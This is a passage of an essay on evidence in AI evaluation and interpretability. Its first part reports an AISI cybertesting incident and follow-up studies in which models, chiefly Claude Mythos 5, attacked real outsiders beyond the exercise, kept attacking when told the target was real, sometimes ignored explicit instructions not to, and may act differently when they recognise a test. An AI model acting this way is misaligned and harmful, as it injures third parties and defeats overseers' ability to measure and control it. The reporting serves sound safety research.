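Tests can also measure what a model tends to do, which is a different phenomenon from what it can do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 such runs out of 43 for the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5. That is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 35, but the estimate applies only to this challenge because every run used it.

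In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attacked an outsider whom it described as a simulated part of the exercise. A single event like this could have been a fluke. AISI (2026) followed up in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), describes the experiments.

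They took the summary of earlier work that the model would have had just before the harmful step and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 statements indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access generated the responses to the model's actions. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, for a total of 225 runs per model.

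Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs with 16 added statements. This does not establish that it would always do so, since a model that stopped 11 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of never stopping in 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. When asked directly in the same situation, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. The replays therefore show that the event was repeatable and that a lack of information does not explain it.

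The replay rate is not comparable with the original 21 per cent, because each replay starts from a history that had already brought the model to the point of attacking. It measures how often the model then attacks, not how often it reaches that point.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how widespread the behaviour is using 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each beginning with a record of failed attempts at the assigned task. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 did not attempt it in any run.

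Freiesleben and Zezulka's second condition matters here because the 500 runs of Mythos 5 were five attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If all 500 were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points. If attempts at the same scenario always ended the same way, the margin would be nearly 10 points, as if there were only 100 runs. Either way, Mythos 5 is far ahead of the other models.

Models with equal rates can also have different tendencies. In Opus 5.5's written reasoning, the stated reason for not going through with an attack was mostly that attacking was harmful or outside the task. In GPT-5.5's, it was mostly practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, which may have lowered its rate.

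OpenAI's own test ranks the models differently. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's scenarios, Astra went to the final step more often than Sol. The two tests set different thresholds, so both results may be correct. But Bogen and Woodward warn about effects that vary with the procedure, and neither number alone supports a general claim about how well Astra stays within its instructions.

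### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes remark that they are being tested, which complicates these rates in two ways. If a model concludes that its environment is simulated, it may act more recklessly than it would in real use, making the measured rate too high. If it concludes that the test is of its own conduct, it may behave better than usual, making the rate too low. In the neutral-current experiments, by contrast, stray neutrons could produce events that looked like neutral currents, but the neutrinos would have behaved the same way outside the experiment.

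In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained a statement that the simulator's responses were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent result hard to interpret. Such statements appeared in 24 per cent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and in under 10 per cent for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in runs with these statements as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also described a real person as simulated.

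Recognition of the test's purpose matters most for the newer Anthropic models, whose rates are close to zero. In their reasoning, these models mentioned that they might be in an alignment test, a test of whether a model acts as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute it to training.

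If a model never attacks when it recognises the test, and otherwise attacks at rate r, its measured attack rate is (1 − a)r, where a is the share of runs in which it recognises the test. By this rough calculation, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise the test in 99.5 per cent of runs for awareness alone to explain its score of 0.3 per cent, assuming it has the same underlying attack rate as Mythos 5, 60 per cent. That is a large share, but a smaller one would still hide part of the tendency.

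Researchers cannot read *a* directly from the written reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in 2 per cent of cases, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified one in 45 per cent. It may have recognised many tests without writing so, or the question itself may have prompted the inference. Dropping the runs in which the model mentions a test would therefore differ from dropping leaked items, because the model may have silently recognised the test in many of the remaining runs. More realistic scenarios, which AISI is working on, would be a better remedy, as putting the tank underground was for Davis.

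## From activations, attributions and features to claims about a model

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can recompute its activations for any input, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, quote the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, who see this as an advantage over studying people: "we have perfect internal access to LLMs" (large language models).

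The same calculation also works for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so deriving an activation cannot show that it represents anything. The derivation explains why the activation was 3.1 for one sentence, but it does not show whether the activation would also be high for other sentences on the same topic, or whether the rest of the network uses it.

The chemist's readings varied because of disturbances she could not control, but in interpretability research most of the variation comes from researchers' own choices, such as their inputs, method and settings. Some also comes from the seed, a number that fixes the random starting point of a training run. Running the network on the same sentence again tests almost nothing, so researchers have to vary one of those choices or the seed instead.

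### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the attribution maps. With some methods, the maps hardly changed even though the classifier could no longer classify images, and they mostly traced edges in the photograph. Other methods, including one that measures the output's sensitivity to each pixel, passed the test.

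Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the activations of copies with random weights. Another language model described each sampled feature based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples activated the feature.

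The scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped for the largest model, but the random copies scored lower for the smallest. One feature from a random copy responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". Even a random network turns each word or word fragment into its own consistent pattern of numbers, which an autoencoder can pick out.

Heap and colleagues also ran the trained models on noise, giving each word a new random pattern every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. This control is closer to the covered source in Vienna than the random network is, because it removes everything the features could be about, and the method did not detect anything that wasn't there. Using a random network removes only what the model has learned, and the text still affects the activations. The "Stark" feature is therefore not necessarily an artefact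 of the autoencoder, since the word is in the text. But structure in the text confounds any claim about what the model learned.

The networks did differ on one measure. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random copies they stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that autoencoders have found something learned, but they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

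*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random-weight control into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard methods found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the very large number of comparisons. The proposed test applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and calculates

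p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The test changes what we can conclude from some standard findings. A probe is a simple model trained to read a property off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones much better than guessing, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The film review result does not mean that BERT has no information about sentiment. Even a random copy gives "dreadful" a pattern of its own, and a probe can learn that reviews containing the word tend to be bad.

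A third experiment used probes to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained model's word vectors, the lists of numbers the network first uses to represent each word. Those vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers add geographical information, but most of it was already in the word vectors. Since training also produced those vectors, a researcher testing whether the model as a whole had learned geography would need to randomise them too.

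### The same data, different features

A feature may reflect something learned and still depend on the luck of one run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the activations of one Pythia model. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only the seed differed. To compare two features, they used the cosine similarity of their directions a and b,

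cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. An algorithm then gave every feature in one autoencoder a partner in the other, choosing the pairs so that average similarity was as high as possible.

An autoencoder has one direction for detecting each feature and another for writing it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

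Many of the unmatched features had good descriptions, so a good description does not guarantee that another run will find the same feature. An unmatched feature may still be real, because the other run may have missed it.

The share of stable features also depends on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with three seeds and varied how many features could be active at once. The share of features that were stable across seeds was 64 per cent with 64 active features, 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. With 256, most features were nearly or entirely inactive, but even among the active ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

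Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on activations from 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly as good, but only 2 per cent of the features matched, rising to 29 per cent with 50 million tokens.

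Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation more favourable to the method. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, another older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but many features nearly always reappeared, while a smaller, unstable group almost never did. Deleting unstable features damaged the reconstruction less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. Although the unstable features did not recur individually, together they covered much the same range of directions in different runs.

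If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, the phenomenon behind many unstable features is a region of the network's activations, and the way an autoencoder divides that region into individual features is partly an artefact of the random seed. Similarly, two surveyors can divide the same field differently by laying their grids at different angles.

Recurrence across autoencoder seeds is a useful minimum requirement, but the runs share a method and usually the data, so they can agree on something the method itself produces. Laboratories kept finding mesosomes in bacteria, for example, because they prepared the cells with the same chemicals, which produced the mesosomes. Agreement between different methods would be more convincing. Changing the autoencoder's seed also leaves the language model unchanged, so recurrence supports a claim about that model, not its family.

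### Too many patterns

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, raised an objection to Bogen and Woodward that these results make more pressing. Any set of data, he pointed out, is the sum of a simple pattern and a remainder, for example

F(x) = (a sin ωx + b cos ωx) + R(x)

Since R(x) is whatever the pattern leaves over, one can choose any values for a, b and ω. Every data set therefore contains infinitely many patterns, each with its own amount of noise. McAllister argues that requiring a pattern to be stable or simple doesn't help, because infinitely many patterns would still qualify, and someone would have to decide how simple a pattern must be. He concluded that investigators stipulate which patterns count as phenomena rather than discovering them. For example, one investigator may choose the constancy of lead's melting point, while another chooses its dependence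 on air pressure.

The five readings from the melting of lead fit a constant temperature of 327.5 °C with a little noise. They also fit a fourth-degree curve with no noise. That curve predicts a sixth reading of 321.6 °C, so the chemist can discard the curve if she reads 327.6 °C instead. McAllister could correctly answer that infinitely many other curves pass through all six points.

Woodward replied in 2011 that the inference rests on empirical assumptions, such as that the scatter comes from impurities and a lagging sensor. McAllister treats noise as just the mathematical gap between a pattern and the data, but Woodward thinks it has causes, so the chemist can use purer lead or a better sensor and see whether the scatter shrinks. She can study the effect of pressure instead, but she cannot stipulate what that effect is. This answer seems sufficient for lead, but it depends on having assumptions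 strong enough to exclude the rival patterns.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a case in which the usual assumptions are too weak. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for every explanation of the network's computation that met the field's standards.

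One common approach is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is removed, and then interpret its units as steps in a calculation. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations. Another approach is to start from an algorithm and look for where the network might carry it out. Researchers replace an internal value with the value from a different input and check that the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

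The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

The researchers know every weight and still have to pick an explanation, which seems to support McAllister. But nobody doubts that the network computes "exclusive or". The competing explanations are of how it does so, and some of them survive only because the tests are lenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. It still gives the right answers if one unit is removed, so A alone, B alone and both together all count as perfect circuits.

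Suppose a researcher forces A to 0 while X is 1. The network still outputs 1 because of B, but the explanation that mentions only A predicts 0. Forcing B to 0 rules out the explanation that mentions only B in the same way. The researcher has eliminated both explanations by gathering evidence, as Woodward would expect, rather than by stipulation.

This remedy has limits, because the 159 matches had already passed a test with interventions. Some rival explanations may survive every test that researchers can feasibly run. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this might not matter if the purpose is only to predict or control the network, but it does matter to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses. Their networks are very small, and the problem may be less severe in large language models, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects it to disappear with size to show why it should.

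### The same representation in other contexts

Choosing a name for a representation raises a similar problem. Suppose a probe learns to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Friedman and Duede object that the model may be representing something else, such as what most people believe, since truth and common belief nearly coincide in an ordinary set of statements. They cite a probe that was trained on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones, so it had not learned to detect truth in general.

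They argue that researchers should begin with behaviour in many contexts. For example, philosophers distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes. Belief should respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance also varies with what is at stake. Researchers cannot tell the two apart with a probe trained on one list of sentences, but they might by changing the evidence and the stakes. For a language model, changing the context can mean changing the instructions, the tools or the earlier conversation.

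Bogen and Woodward gave much the same advice about frontal lobe damage. The argument is strong against naming a representation from a single data set, but weaker against internal methods in general, because researchers can also vary the context for a probe. For example, they could test it on common misconceptions to separate truth from popular belief. Behavioural tests also have confounding factors, such as models detecting that they are being tested. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute, but deny that they can make up most of the work.

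### Induction heads

The evidence for induction heads is stronger than the evidence for most findings about the inside of language models, because it comes from several kinds of experiment. An attention head is a component that, at each token, gathers information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, the head helps the model continue "Mrs" with "Dalloway".

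In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to better predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This ability improved abruptly early in training, just as the induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form these heads, showed no such jump, but it appeared when the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced the ability.

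These experiments have different weaknesses, and the agreement between CERN and NAL was convincing for the same reason. Something else might have formed at the same time as the heads, but that would not explain why removing the heads did damage. For large models, however, the evidence was mostly correlational.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared two kinds of attention head, induction heads and function-vector heads. As Friedman and Duede explain, researchers find the heads that matter most when a model learns a task from a few examples, average each head's output over many examples and add up the results. The sum, called a function vector, can make the model perform the task.

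Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind of head, induction and function-vector, from 12 models. The ability to learn a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Some heads belong to both kinds, so removing induction heads without accounting for the overlap can make them look more important than they are. The two studies also measured different things. A model can get better at predicting the 500th token by copying names, which is a different ability from working out from three examples that it should translate into French. "In-context learning" may therefore cover at least two phenomena with different mechanisms.

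Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, and they suggest that copying may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Researchers can still find induction heads by giving a model a repeated random sequence and checking which heads attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. That test does not assume that induction heads explain most in-context learning, so researchers could change their view of how much the heads explain without giving up the heads as a phenomenon.
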